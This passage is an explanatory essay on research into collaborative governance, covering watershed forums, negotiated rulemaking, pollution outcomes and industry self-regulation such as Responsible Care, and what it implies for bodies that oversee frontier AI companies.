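# When Collaborative Governance Works, and What That Implies for Overseeing Frontier AI

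## What collaborative governance is

Collaborative governance is an arrangement in which public agencies and non-state parties make decisions together on a public matter, in a formal forum that aims for consensus. In a typical case, farmers, towns, builders and conservation groups depend on the same river basin for water, and a county calls them together to write a plan that each of them can accept. Governments have also used it in policing, schools, public health, job training and the drafting of regulations. Researchers have studied it for decades, mainly to find out when it works and when it fails. Whether it could help oversee the most capable AI models is a newer question, and much of the answer depends on how closely today's AI bodies resemble the forums in those studies.

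The practice of collaborative governance came before the theory. Ansell and Gash, in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (2008), trace it to many local experiments, often in reaction to earlier failures: rules that cost too much, interest groups that deadlocked, and agencies whose experts no longer commanded deference. According to Voets, Brandsen and colleagues in *Collaborative Governance* (2021), the term goes back to 1978, when writers on education used it for new ways of teaching. It spread among scholars of government only from the mid-1990s. Ansell and Gash's article is the most cited work in the field, and later writers tend to start from its definition, even if only to widen it.

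### Six criteria and a watershed

Ansell and Gash define collaborative governance as an arrangement in which at least one public agency brings outside stakeholders directly into a "collective decision-making process that is formal, consensus-oriented, and deliberative" in order to make or carry out public policy, or to run public programmes or assets. A stakeholder here is any person or organisation, including a public agency, that can affect a decision or is affected by it.

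This gives six criteria, and Washington State's watershed planning law is a convenient test case. Under that law, a "planning unit" of local governments and nongovernmental members writes a plan for the water in one drainage area.

1. A public body starts the forum. It may do so by choice or because a statute or court order obliges it to. In the bill that the Washington State Legislature considered in 1997–98, the largest county in the area, the cities that use or draw the most water and the biggest water utility had to agree unanimously to begin. They then had to invite the Indian tribe with the largest reservation there. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 90.82.060* (2023), these "initiating governments" also settle, with the governor's office, how many seats state agencies get.

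2. Non-state parties take part. Cooperation among agencies alone does not count, however useful it may be. Washington's planning units have nongovernmental members, and those members have a vote.

3. The non-state parties help to decide. Ansell and Gash are firm that asking people for their views is not enough, although an agency may keep the final legal authority. In Washington the planning unit approves the plan first and only then submits it to the counties. If the counties reject it, the plan goes back to the unit with recommendations, and a second failure ends the process, as the copy of the statute on FindLaw sets out. How much influence the counties have in practice is harder to read off the statute. The commissioners in Clallam County's *Watershed Planning* account adopted the plan for the Elwha and Dungeness rivers in 2005 only "as amended", after eight months of hearings, outreach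 and amendment.

4. The forum is formal and meets as a group. Agencies and lobbyists have always influenced each other informally, and Ansell and Gash want to keep that out. The Clallam County plan came from two teams with regular meetings, one monthly and one twice a month, while the county administered the grants.

5. The forum aims at consensus, even if it does not get there. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 90.82.130 Plan approval* has a fallback for this: a plan passes if all members agree, or if the government members agree among themselves and a majority of the nongovernmental members vote for it. Any one government can therefore block a plan, and a lone nongovernmental member cannot.

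6. The matter is public. Water supply for a whole basin qualifies. Mediation between two landowners over a fence does not.

Forums vary in how they turn agreement into a decision. In California, the Sacramento region's Water Forum has each member organisation approve its agreement separately. Its members range from the Sacramento Association of Realtors to Friends of the River. The latest version of the agreement, which covers the period to 2050, took more than five years to negotiate. When the City of Sacramento approved it, 17 other members had already done so, and the Water Forum described the approval process as half complete.

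### What falls outside the definition

Collaborative governance is most easily confused with consultation. An agency that runs a survey or a focus group collects opinions and then decides alone, and the participants never deliberate with one another. Advisory committees are a borderline case. Ansell and Gash would include a committee whose advice feeds closely into the decision, but they add that advisory committees are often far removed from decision-making.

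In industry self-regulation, companies write rules for themselves. They may do so formally and by consensus, and the rules may be good, but no public agency takes part, so self-regulation fails the first criterion.

A contract between a government and a company involves both public and private parties, but they don't necessarily make decisions jointly. A city that pays a firm to run its buses has to coordinate with the firm, but the two need not set transport policy together. Voets and colleagues similarly distinguish contracting out, which follows an economic logic, from collaborative governance, which implies joint decisions and shared accountability.

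Ansell and Gash contrast collaborative governance with two other approaches. In managerialism, an agency makes rules alone, relying on its own experts and a closed process, though it may consult widely before it decides. In adversarial politics, groups fight to win in the legislature or the courts and cooperate only when it suits them. Some arrangements combine features of these approaches. In regulatory negotiation, for instance, the affected parties help draft a rule but the agency has the last word, and Ansell and Gash accept this as collaborative governance.

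### The model in four blocks

Ansell and Gash built a four-part model from 137 published cases. Most of these cases looked at how well the parties worked together, and few looked at real-world results.

Starting conditions are the parties' differences in power, money and knowledge, their incentives to join, and their history of cooperation or conflict. Institutional design covers the ground rules, such as who may join, how open the proceedings are, and whether the forum is the only place where the matter can be settled. Leadership in this model is facilitative. Leaders guide and protect the joint process instead of dictating the result, and they may also help weaker parties take part effectively. These three blocks shape the last one, the collaborative process, which Ansell and Gash draw as a cycle.

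Suppose irrigators and conservationists in a basin have been at odds for years. Talking face to face gives them a chance to drop some of their stereotypes about each other and build a little trust. With trust they can risk commitment, which here means believing that bargaining in good faith is the best way to get what they want. Commitment doesn't require altruism, since a developer may commit simply because bargaining is the surest way to get houses built. Committed parties can then work towards a shared understanding of the problem and the relevant facts. That makes small wins possible, meaning early, concrete joint results such as a set of river measurements that both sides accept. These wins give everyone a reason to keep negotiating, and the next round starts with more trust.

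The cycle can also weaken collaboration. If one party threatens to walk out, the others become less committed. Ansell and Gash concede that the drawing greatly simplifies the process, and that it was hard to know where in the cycle to begin describing it.

They make conditional statements and do not claim that collaboration is good in general. For example, where the parties have a history of antagonism, collaboration will probably fail unless they depend heavily on one another or somebody takes active steps to repair trust.

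### A wider framework

*An Integrative Framework for Collaborative Governance* (Emerson, Nabatchi and Balogh, 2012) defines the term more broadly, as any process or structure of public decision-making that engages people across the boundaries of agencies, levels of government or sectors to "carry out a public purpose that could not otherwise be accomplished". This definition includes a commission of several states that manages a shared river, as well as a community group that invites an agency to join it.

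Emerson and colleagues picture three nested boxes. The outermost is the system context, which includes law, politics, the economy, the state of the resource and past failures to deal with the problem. Four drivers emerge from this context and can start a collaboration: leadership, incentives that make the issue pressing, interdependence (the degree to which each party needs the others to reach its own goal) and uncertainty. Uncertainty is not on Ansell and Gash's list. Emerson and colleagues include it because a party with perfect information about a problem and its solution could act alone, so shared ignorance gives parties a reason to collaborate. They propose that at least one driver is necessary, and that collaboration becomes more likely as more are present.

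The middle box is the collaborative governance "regime", the settled pattern of working across boundaries. Inside it, three things reinforce one another. The parties explore their interests, define the problem, deliberate and reach decisions ("principled engagement"). They come to trust and understand each other ("shared motivation"). They also acquire the rules, leadership, knowledge and money to act together ("capacity for joint action"). The actions that follow, such as issuing a permit or restoring a stretch of river, may change conditions, and those changes alter the context and the regime.

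| | Ansell and Gash | Emerson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start it | A public agency or institution | Government, companies or civic groups |
| Who must take part | At least one agency, plus non-state parties | Parties from different agencies, levels of government or sectors |
| Formality | Formal forum that meets as a group | Formal or informal |
| Surroundings | Conditions at the start | A context that can intervene at any time, for example through an election or a drought |
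| Face-to-face talk | Necessary, though not sufficient | Helpful early on, not always essential |
| Understanding | The parties agree on the problem or the goal | The parties respect each other's positions and may still disagree |

The treatment of surroundings seems an improvement, since a forum that began in good conditions can lose them partway through. The wider scope lets researchers compare many more arrangements, but those arrangements have less in common.

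Critics have complained about this looseness in the field as a whole. Batory and Svensson (2019), in *The fuzzy concept of collaborative governance*, reviewed 40 articles closely and the abstracts of 704. They found that definitions differ on whether non-state parties must take part, who starts and drives the process, whether individual citizens count or only organisations, how long the arrangement lasts, which stage of policy it covers, and whether its purpose is assumed to be worthy. One article they cite treated civic festivals as collaborative governance because public and private partners put them on together. They worry that a government can claim the label without making any real effort to involve outsiders. The language of cooperation is easy to misuse in this way. Batory and Svensson mention Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary, which used "national cooperation" to mean the country's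 supposed unity behind its leader.

Voets and colleagues add that even Ansell and Gash's narrow definition overlaps with half a dozen neighbouring terms. They also object that both frameworks idealise the process and do not account for gaps in power and information. The second objection is unfair to Ansell and Gash, who include such gaps among their starting conditions, as Voets and colleagues themselves report a few pages earlier. The charge of idealising is better supported. *A systematic review of conflict within collaborative governance* (Torfing, Payandeh and colleagues, *Policy & Politics*, 2025) found that researchers pay little attention to deep ideological, structural or historical differences that parties cannot easily negotiate away.

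The narrow definition is more useful for judging AI bodies. It gives six specific criteria to check, and Ansell and Gash chose their cases to fit it, so their findings apply most directly to forums that meet it.

### Five conditions

The two frameworks use different vocabularies, but they largely agree on what helps or hinders a forum. Their lists boil down to five conditions:

1. Reasons to take part. Parties join and stay when they need one another and when their outside option, meaning what they could get through the courts, through lobbying or by acting alone, looks worse. The threat of law, the prospect that government will impose rules if voluntary cooperation fails, can make it look worse.
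2. Balanced power and knowledge. A party without staff, money or technical expertise may be present at every meeting and still have little effect on the result.
3. Trust. Parties who expect bad faith hold back information and commit to nothing.
4. Suitable leadership. Much depends on the convenor, the person or body that calls the forum together and runs it, and on whether the parties accept that convenor as fair.
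5. Sound forum rules. These settle who belongs, how decisions come about, what outsiders can see and how long it all may take.

All five are matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Ansell and Gash found that parties with little trust could still collaborate if they were highly interdependent. Where interdependence is weak, trust is also hard to build, because the parties keep considering their alternatives.

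### Frontier AI and the bodies around it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, summarise a contract and answer a medical question without separate training for each task. Building one takes large clusters of specialised chips, which only "a handful of firms and states" have, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The companies that build these models publish their own safety frameworks, but these vary in scope, thresholds and enforceability, according to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026).

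An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. An industry forum is an association in which AI companies cooperate on safety and make joint commitments. A standards body is an organisation whose committees write technical specifications that firms and regulators can adopt.

Some of these bodies meet only part of Ansell and Gash's definition, and the more of the six criteria a body fails, the weaker the case for applying findings from river basins to it. If a safety institute tests a company's model by arrangement with that company, a public agency and a private party are working together, but there is no collective forum and no one else has a say. A forum whose members are all companies is self-regulation, even if it often consults officials. A standards committee may come closer because it meets formally and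 seeks consensus, but industry may have started it, and the people the models affect may have no seat.

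## Does collaboration improve results, and how is that measured?

Whether collaboration improves results depends on what counts as a result. Researchers assess collaborative forums on three levels, and a forum can do well on one and badly on another.

Suppose phosphorus from farm fields and a town's sewage works feeds algae in a river until the fish die. The county brings together farmers, the sewage utility, anglers and the state water agency. The process outcome is what happens among them, such as whether they agree, whether the farmers and anglers trust each other more than before, and whether they are glad they came. The output is what the forum produces, in this case a plan for farmers to leave a strip of grass along every stream and for the utility to install better filters. The real-world outcome is the change the county wanted, which is less phosphorus, less algae and more fish.

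The levels are only loosely connected. The forum may be so friendly that nobody pushes for a demanding plan, and a good plan may never be carried out. The river may also get cleaner because a dairy upstream closes, not because of the forum. Graham Ambrose and Mark Imperial (2025) studied the step from planning to action in 31 collaborations in four US coastal watersheds. According to a summary from North Carolina State University, groups that did not plan for that step were less successful at carrying out projects, although the extra planning took time.

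A forum on AI would have the same three levels of results. Officials and companies might come to trust each other, they might publish a testing standard, and the number of serious accidents might or might not fall.

Process outcomes are the easiest to measure, because researchers can ask the people who took part. Judging an output means reading the plan and deciding how good it is. Measuring a real-world outcome requires sampling the river for years and estimating what would have happened without the forum. There is much more research on process outcomes than on real-world outcomes.

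### What Ansell and Gash's cases can support

Ansell and Gash originally planned a more ambitious study than the one they published. They collected their 137 cases through keyword searches of journals in fields from public health to international relations, and by following up citations. They then intended to code the features of each case as numbers and test statistically which features were associated with success.

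Ansell and Gash's attempt to score the case studies failed for two reasons. The studies had no common vocabulary, so Ansell and Gash were still working out how to describe the cases while trying to score them. The studies had also been written for very different purposes, so they often lacked data needed for the scoring.

They switched to a method they call successive approximation. They built a model from a first batch of studies, which deliberately included the best-known theoretical writings. They then drew further batches at random, checked the model against each one and revised it, for four rounds in all. Towards the end the two disagreed about how to represent some of the main relationships, and they used the last round to settle this. They admit to "a large element of art" in the process.

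The "tests" in this method are therefore weaker than the word suggests, because they check how well the model describes the next batch of cases without comparing how often forums succeed with and without a given condition. Ansell and Gash also kept the model simple by favouring common findings over rarer ones. Frequent mention is some evidence that a condition matters, but a condition may also come up often because earlier writers had told others to look for it. The search covered only literature in English, so American cases are overrepresented. Disputes over natural resources are too, which Ansell and Gash attribute to the importance of collaboration in local resource disputes.

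A bigger limit is the shortage of evidence on real-world results. In the typical case study, researchers asked whether the parties bargained in good faith, looked for mutual gains, reached consensus and were satisfied. Ansell and Gash concede that such studies cannot show whether collaboration works better than adversarial politics or managerialism. The same limit applies to the five conditions, which are mainly conditions for getting people to work together. Other evidence is needed to show whether working together improves results such as a river's water quality.

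### Asking the participants

One shortcut is to ask participants whether conditions have improved. In *How do environmental governance processes shape evaluation of outcomes by stakeholders?*, Plummer, Dzyundzyak and colleagues (2017) surveyed 66 people involved in running four biosphere reserves, two in Canada and two in Sweden. These are areas recognised by UNESCO that are intended to combine conservation with economic development. People who had taken part in more activities rated the process more highly, and people who rated the process more highly also gave higher ratings to its social and ecological results. Activities and process ratings together accounted for 56% of the variation in the ratings of results.

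This is weak evidence about the reserves themselves. The same person rated the process and the results on the same form, so anyone who viewed the project favorably would score both highly. The reserves' managers also chose whom to invite. Plummer and colleagues defend the method by arguing that participants know the work best, but they accept that their results don't support a claim about effectiveness.

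### The dispute over negotiated rules

There was a long argument in American administrative law over what to measure. A federal agency normally drafts a regulation itself, publishes the draft, takes public comments and then issues the final rule. In negotiated rule-making, also called regulatory negotiation, a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and agency staff first tries to agree on the draft, which then goes through the usual public comments. Congress endorsed the procedure in a 1990 law and made that law permanent in 1996, largely because supporters promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits.

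Coglianese (1997) checked those two promises in *Assessing Consensus*. He found that federal agencies had announced 67 negotiated rule-makings by the end of 1996, of which 35 had produced a final rule, 19 were still pending and 13 had been abandoned. The 35 made up 0.07% of all final rules since 1983. Negotiated rules took 2.8 years on average and conventional ones 3.0, a difference of about three months.

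More surprisingly, opponents went to court over six of the 12 negotiated rules issued by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had used the procedure more than any other agency. That is a rate of 50%, against 26% for EPA rules in general and 35% for its major ones. Coglianese suggested that formal negotiation can widen the range of possible conflicts.

Philip Harter, a lawyer who had promoted negotiated rulemaking since the early 1980s, replied that Coglianese had the wrong start and end dates for some rules and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. Harter calculated that, with these corrections, negotiation cut rulemaking time by about 32%. He also pointed out that none of the rules challenged in court was the one the committee had agreed on. Coglianese answered him in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001). The Congressional Research Service's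 *Negotiated Rulemaking* still treats whether negotiation saves time and whether it reduces lawsuits as open questions.

Twelve rules is a very small sample. With four challenges instead of six, the rate would have been 33%, about the same as for major rules. It is also hard to know which way the choice of rules biases the comparison. When interviewers asked participants why the agency had picked a particular rule for negotiation, some said the issues were simple and others said there was a lot of conflict. Coglianese himself warns that a lawsuit does not prove a process failed, since companies and agencies often sue each other while keeping up a working relationship.

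*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) argued that time and lawsuits are not the most important measures, and that people's acceptance of a rule matters at least as much. The evidence came from interviews that Langbein had carried out with Cornelius Kerwin. They first interviewed more than 100 participants in eight EPA negotiations, then participants in six conventional EPA rule-makings matched to the negotiated ones by period, subject, complexity and depth of disagreement. Both groups answered the same questions about their own rule, and nobody had to compare the two procedures.

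Participants in the negotiations gave an average overall rating of 2.1 on a scale from −5 to +5, and 79% gave a positive one. They reported more learning and greater satisfaction than participants in conventional rule-making, and thought the resulting rules were better. They were still more satisfied after the researchers controlled for how much each person's organisation gained from the rule and how efficient that person thought it was. Freeman and Langbein call this the "legitimacy benefit", meaning that people involved in making a rule find it more acceptable. They infer that negotiating face to face and as a group helped produce it, though they say the data do not isolate the cause.

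Coglianese had already seen the first phase and a draft of the second, and had several criticisms. Seven of the eight negotiations had ended in agreement, and only six of the 101 people interviewed came from the eighth. The researchers had dropped a contentious negotiation on protecting farmworkers because they had trouble finding the participants. Asked whether the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, 85% said yes after negotiation and 76% after conventional rule-making, a difference that was not statistically significant.

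Freeman and Langbein also discuss the worry that people who have spent months on a committee will want to believe it was worthwhile. They think this hardly matters, because acceptance is valuable whatever the psychological reason for it. That is a fair answer if the aim is a rule that the committee's members will accept, but it does not show whether the rule makes the air cleaner. Kerwin and Langbein measured the quality of the rules only by asking participants, and neither side of the dispute measured pollution.

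### Stronger provisions on paper

For outputs, the best evidence comes from a database that a group at Leuphana University in Germany built from published case studies. *Learning in participatory environmental governance* (Newig, Jager and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. The group found more than 2,000 cases of environmental decisions in Western democracies, kept the 639 with enough detail to code, and drew 307 of those at random. The cases range from ordinary administrative decisions to highly collaborative ones. Three trained raters read each case and scored it on 259 variables. The group managed the kind of coding that Ansell and Gash had given up on, though this required a fixed scheme, three readers per case and the exclusion of most of the cases they found.

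The main score measures the environmental standard of the decision. A plan gets 0 if it leaves things on their existing path, 4 if it comes close to the best anyone could have done with the knowledge of the time, and −4 if it comes close to the worst. In the phosphorus example, a plan that only listed the filters the utility was going to buy anyway would score about 0. The score measures what the plan provides, although Newig and colleagues sometimes call it an environmental outcome.

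In a 2023 meta-analysis of 305 cases from 22 countries, the same group tested whether three features of a process go with a stronger decision: how intensively participants and organisers communicated, how far participants could shape the decision ("power delegation"), and how well the process represented the different interests. All three did, even after the researchers controlled for what the lead agency had wanted from the start. This control matters because an agency that already favours strict protection might also be more willing to share power with people who agree with it.

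Power delegation was the most stable predictor. Intensive communication predicted stronger provisions for nature conservation but not for environmental health. Participants' own pro-environmental views were another strong predictor, though this varied a good deal with the context. A strong output may therefore come from the choice of members as much as from the quality of their discussion.

In the 2019 analysis, with other factors held constant, a forum one standard deviation higher on power delegation had an environmental score about 0.21 standard deviations higher. The figures for trust and for a cooperative attitude among the parties were 0.20 and 0.19. The figure for communication, 0.07, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. These effects are modest, and all the factors together explained about a third of the variation in scores.

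The 2019 analysis also found no significant effect from the representation of non-state groups, but the 2023 analysis did find an effect. Both use nearly the same cases, so the difference presumably comes from how the researchers built their variables and models. The finding on power delegation looks more solid because it holds in both.

The 2019 paper focused mainly on learning, which many writers expect to be how good discussion leads to good decisions. Considered alone, learning through deliberation was associated with stronger decisions. Learning no longer had a separate effect once the analysis included features such as power delegation and trust.

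### Measured water quality

Scott (2015), in *Does Collaboration Make Any Difference?*, went further and used data on the streams themselves. The EPA sampled 1,392 randomly chosen streams in 2004–05 and returned to 357 of them in 2008–09. Scott searched official documents, plans and websites to find which of the 357 watersheds had a collaborative group that included at least one government body. Because plans take time to affect a stream, Scott counted a sample as coming from a watershed with a group only if the group had been active for at least four years. This left 233 samples with a group and 481 without.

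Directly comparing watersheds with and without groups would mislead, because the conditions that lead people to form a group also affect water quality. Scott therefore estimated how likely each watershed was to have a group, given its land use, population density, income, size, number of pollution permits and rate of enforcement. Scott then used two models to predict water quality at every site, one as if it had a group and the other as if it did not, and combined the predictions using the estimated likelihoods as weights, so that the comparison was between otherwise similar watersheds. Estimated water quality was better with a group on four of six measures.

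| Measure | Difference in watersheds with a group |
|---|---|
| Phosphorus | 22% lower |
| Nitrogen | 23% lower |
| Cloudiness of the water | 21% lower |
| Natural cover for fish in the stream | 15% higher |
| Plant cover on the banks | No detectable difference |
| Insects and other small animals on the stream bed | No detectable difference |

Scott has an explanation for the last two rows. Plant cover at the sampling point depends mostly on the landowner, whom a group may be unable to influence. Life on the stream bed recovers slowly, and the effects of logging can last for 40 years. When Scott counted only groups that had been active for at least eight years, the effect on stream-bed life became positive and statistically significant. We would expect this if the groups were helping, although the oldest groups may also be in places where people already cared most about their rivers.

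Groups with management duties, such as controlling land use or leading the recovery of an endangered species, seemed to do better than groups that only planned, coordinated or educated. Phosphorus in their waters was 37% lower, and the score for stream-bed life was 27% better. This fits the finding on power delegation, though it comes from different data and a different level of success. Having more types of member made no detectable difference. Having a paid or designated coordinator was associated with clearer water but no other significant gain. Nitrogen was 40% higher where groups had an itemised list of goals than where they had only a mission statement. Groups may write detailed goals where the pollution is worst, but Scott concludes only that listing goals doesn't necessarily help.

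Scott compared pollution levels with and without a group, rather than changes between the two surveys, because many groups were older than the first survey. If a river was already cleaner when its group first met, that difference could appear to be the group's effect. The study also included groups made up entirely of local governments, which would not meet Ansell and Gash's requirement that non-state parties take part. Most groups were broader, with an average of about four other types of member.

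More recent work suggests that a forum's aim matters too. *Unpacking the success among water quality collaborative governance efforts* (2025) coded 56 American cases from the literature. In government-led collaborations, motives and goals helped to explain whether water quality improved. Some sound collaborations did not improve the water but reduced conflict, produced usable knowledge or widened networks. These results were associated with different factors than cleaner water was, so the paper suggests there may be a trade-off between designing a forum to clean up a river and designing it for another purpose, such as calming a dispute. If so, a list of conditions for success needs to specify which result counts as success.

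### Why the evidence is still weak

Towns willing to join a watershed group would probably have repaired their sewers anyway, and data on income and land use don't fully capture that willingness. Scott acknowledges that the estimates may be too high for this reason but expects the remaining bias to be small. That seems optimistic, since the study does not track changes over time. Interviews with participants have a similar problem because they leave out anyone who stayed away. For example, the Citizens Coal Council turned down a federal agency's invitation to join a negotiated rule-making in 1994, so a survey of participants would have missed it.

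Publication also skews the evidence, because scholars write up forums that interest them, and a forum that fizzled out after three meetings leaves little to write about. The Leuphana group tried to counter this by searching theses, working papers and unpublished reports in four languages. But they then had to drop every case without enough detail, which probably removed many quiet failures. Coglianese cites the political scientist Barry Rabe's 1988 complaint that most research on consensus-building came from people already well disposed towards it.

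Coding by outsiders can carry over errors from the texts they read. The raters in the Leuphana project had usually not seen the forums they scored, so they relied on written accounts. They agreed with each other fairly well, with a reliability of 0.77 where 1 would be perfect, and the group gave more weight to scores in which a rater was confident. But raters can agree on how to read a text that may itself be wrong. If a researcher was impressed by a forum and wrote that the participants had real influence and produced an ambitious plan, the scores for power delegation and environmental standard would both go up, which could explain some of the link between them.

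Scott's coding probably errs in the other direction. With only a few hours for each watershed, Scott may have missed groups that left little trace online and counted their watersheds as having no group, which would tend to hide a real effect.

The studies are also hard to combine. Rose, Newig and Leipold (2025), in *Knowledge Cumulation in Environmental Governance Research*, found that researchers in the field differ widely in their questions, methods and understanding of key concepts. They partly blame academic incentives, which reward novelty over building on earlier results.

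Few studies compare collaboration and regulation as alternatives. Scott's watersheds without a group still had pollution permits and inspectors, so the study compares regulation plus a group with regulation alone. It doesn't show whether an agency would have achieved more by spending the group's money on enforcement. The Leuphana database does include ordinary administrative decisions, but it scores what they provide on paper. Case studies don't help much either, because governments have typically tried collaboration after something else failed. A forum may look good compared with the deadlock before it, or bad because it took on a dispute that others had already failed to resolve.

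## Why parties take part: mutual dependence and the threat of law

A party to a forum has to decide whether to join, whether to stay when the talks go badly, and whether to do what it promised. Each time, it can compare what the forum offers, after allowing for the time spent in meetings, with what it could get elsewhere. In the case of the river with too much phosphorus, the farmers have little reason to spend two years of evenings on a joint plan if their friends in the state legislature will exempt them from any new rule. They have more reason to take part if the legislature has already refused and the town can delay a reservoir they need.

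Nielsen, Sørensen and Torfing (2024) add the state to this comparison in *Drivers of collaborative governance for the green transition*. They describe collaborating parties as writing their own rules "in the shadow of hierarchy", meaning that the state could step in and decide for them.

### Other routes to the same goal

Ansell and Gash conclude that when parties can pursue their goals alone in other venues, collaboration will work only if they see themselves as highly interdependent (proposition 2). Those venues are usually courts, legislatures and friendly officials. A party with strong allies there may never join, or it may join and then take its claim to a judge if it dislikes how things are going.

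Ansell and Gash cite the negotiation scholar Barbara Gray's observation that American environmental groups preferred congressional hearings because they believed they had the advantage there. Similarly, a group that expects to be stronger in two years has good reason not to commit itself now. A forum may therefore have its best chance when no side is confident of winning elsewhere.

Even enemies can collaborate when they depend on each other. In one of Ansell and Gash's cases, a "balance of terror" kept rivals in the process because each feared losing out if it left. Parties who like and trust each other may still fail to collaborate because each finds it easier to act alone.

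### Closing the other routes

The clearest illustration is a dispute over the desert tortoise in Nevada. The federal government had used an emergency procedure to list the tortoise as endangered, which restricted what people could do on land where it lived. Opponents sued, but the court refused to strike down the listing, and successful collaboration followed. Ansell and Gash argue that the ruling removed the courts as an alternative, so anyone who wanted to change how the listing affected them had to negotiate.

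This is one case, and the order of events does not prove a cause. Still, the explanation is plausible because the ruling changed what the parties could expect if they did not collaborate, without making them friendlier or better informed.

A forum's sponsors can't count on a helpful judge. Under the third proposition, if the parties need each other only as long as the forum is the sole venue, the sponsors must persuade courts, legislators and executives in advance to honour its results. In the phosphorus example, the county might ask the state water agency to agree beforehand to write the plan into its permits. Otherwise, a farmer who loses the argument in the forum can reopen it at the agency. Even a signed agreement doesn't rule out a court challenge, as the lawsuits over the EPA's negotiated rules show.

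A forum meant to be the only venue also has to be inclusive. Environmental groups left out of the Fox River Coalition in Wisconsin set up their own forum.

### When is a promise worth keeping?

Joining is often cheap, and the expensive part comes later, when a company has to install the filter or delay the product. A simple model helps here. Suppose a firm has promised to do something costly, and that the government may pass a law if the industry behaves badly. The firm keeps its promise when

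c < p × F + d × L

where

- c is the cost of keeping the promise,
- p is the chance that somebody detects a breach,
- F is the penalty for a detected breach,
- d is the amount by which this firm's own breach raises the chance of a new law,
- L is what that law would cost this firm.

In this invented example, keeping the promise costs a firm $10 million. A firm that breaks it has a 10% chance of being caught and paying a $5 million penalty, so its expected penalty is only $0.5 million. The law would cost each firm $100 million. If every firm breaks its promise, the chance that the law passes rises from 10% to 60%, and each firm contributes equally to that increase.

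| Firms in the industry | One firm's effect on the chance of law | Expected loss from the law | Plus expected penalty | Compared with the $10 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | $50 million | $50.5 million | Keeps the promise |
| 5 | 10 points | $10 million | $10.5 million | Keeps it, just |
| 50 | 1 point | $1 million | $1.5 million | Breaks it |

With 50 firms, each one saves $8.5 million by cheating, whatever the others do. If they all cheat, each faces an extra expected loss of $50 million from the law, and they would all have been better off paying the $10 million. The threat is as large as before, but each firm bears only a fiftieth of the blame. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) describes the same problem in general terms: the industry as a whole often bears the cost of failed self-regulation, so each firm can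 free-ride on the others' efforts.

Better inspection alone may not stop firms from cheating. If auditors catch 90% of breaches but the penalty stays at $5 million, each of the 50 firms faces $4.5 million in expected penalties and $1 million from the law, and still cheats. To deter them, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million at that detection rate, or $90 million if auditors caught only 10% of breaches.

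This result depends on the assumption of equal shares. Suppose instead that lawmakers hold off as long as at least 20 of the 50 firms keep their promises. If exactly 20 do, each of them knows that its own breach would bring the full 50-point increase, so all 20 keep their promises and the other 30 cheat. Dawson and Segerson reached a similar result in a theoretical study of pollution rules, in which a critical number of firms cut pollution to keep a voluntary programme credible while others free-ride. Firms also differ in size, and one that dominates an industry, or whose name the public associates with it, has a larger d and probably a larger L.

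The term d depends on what lawmakers can see. If they can't tell whether firms are keeping a promise, making the promise may be enough to delay the law. The threat also works only if firms' conduct affects whether the law passes. A firm that thinks the law will pass anyway, or will never pass, has nothing to gain on this account from good behaviour.

### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one chemical firm's accident harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry had formed a body to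 regulate itself.

The chemical industry's main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who studies such codes, observes that they have emerged in industries that the public and government see as unsafe or untrustworthy, even though firms can get many of a trade association's benefits without joining.

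Responsible Care is self-regulation, not collaborative governance, but it shows how firms treat a promise when they face a shared threat and little else compels them to keep it.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes listed procedures and left the targets to each firm. The pollution code called for ongoing reductions in waste without saying how large, so a firm could in principle satisfy it by using less office paper. Chief executives signed a self-assessment every year, but no outsider had to verify it. The association could expel a persistent offender, but it had expelled nobody when King and Lenox studied the programme (*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000). One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other.

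In the model's terms, p and F were both close to zero. Some scholars still expected the programme to work because the association held thousands of meetings a year, where executives could embarrass laggards, pick up new values and learn cheaper ways to cut waste. King and Lenox tested whether such informal pressure was enough.

The study used the toxic emissions that plants must report to the EPA, and covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty relative to similar plants.

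Large firms, firms with well-known names and firms that concentrated on chemicals joined more often. The model predicts this, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Firms that polluted more than similar firms also joined more often. They had the most to learn from other members and the most to gain from looking like everyone else.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 a year at the level of whole firms, on a scale where 1 is a standard deviation of emissions among comparable plants. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That second test is weak because it relies only on firms that joined or left during the period. Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After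 1990, however, the yearly improvement sped up by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing attention to firms that had not joined.

Because firms chose whether to join, the programme would look worse than it was if those with the hardest clean-up problems joined for help. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for factors that affected whether a firm joined but not how much a given plant polluted. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example that local pressure might force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That would make membership cheaper for Dow as a whole, so its Louisiana plant would also enter the programme,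 although nothing had changed there.

In a sample of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, those whose owners took part emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants whose owners did not. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so membership offset roughly four years of reductions.

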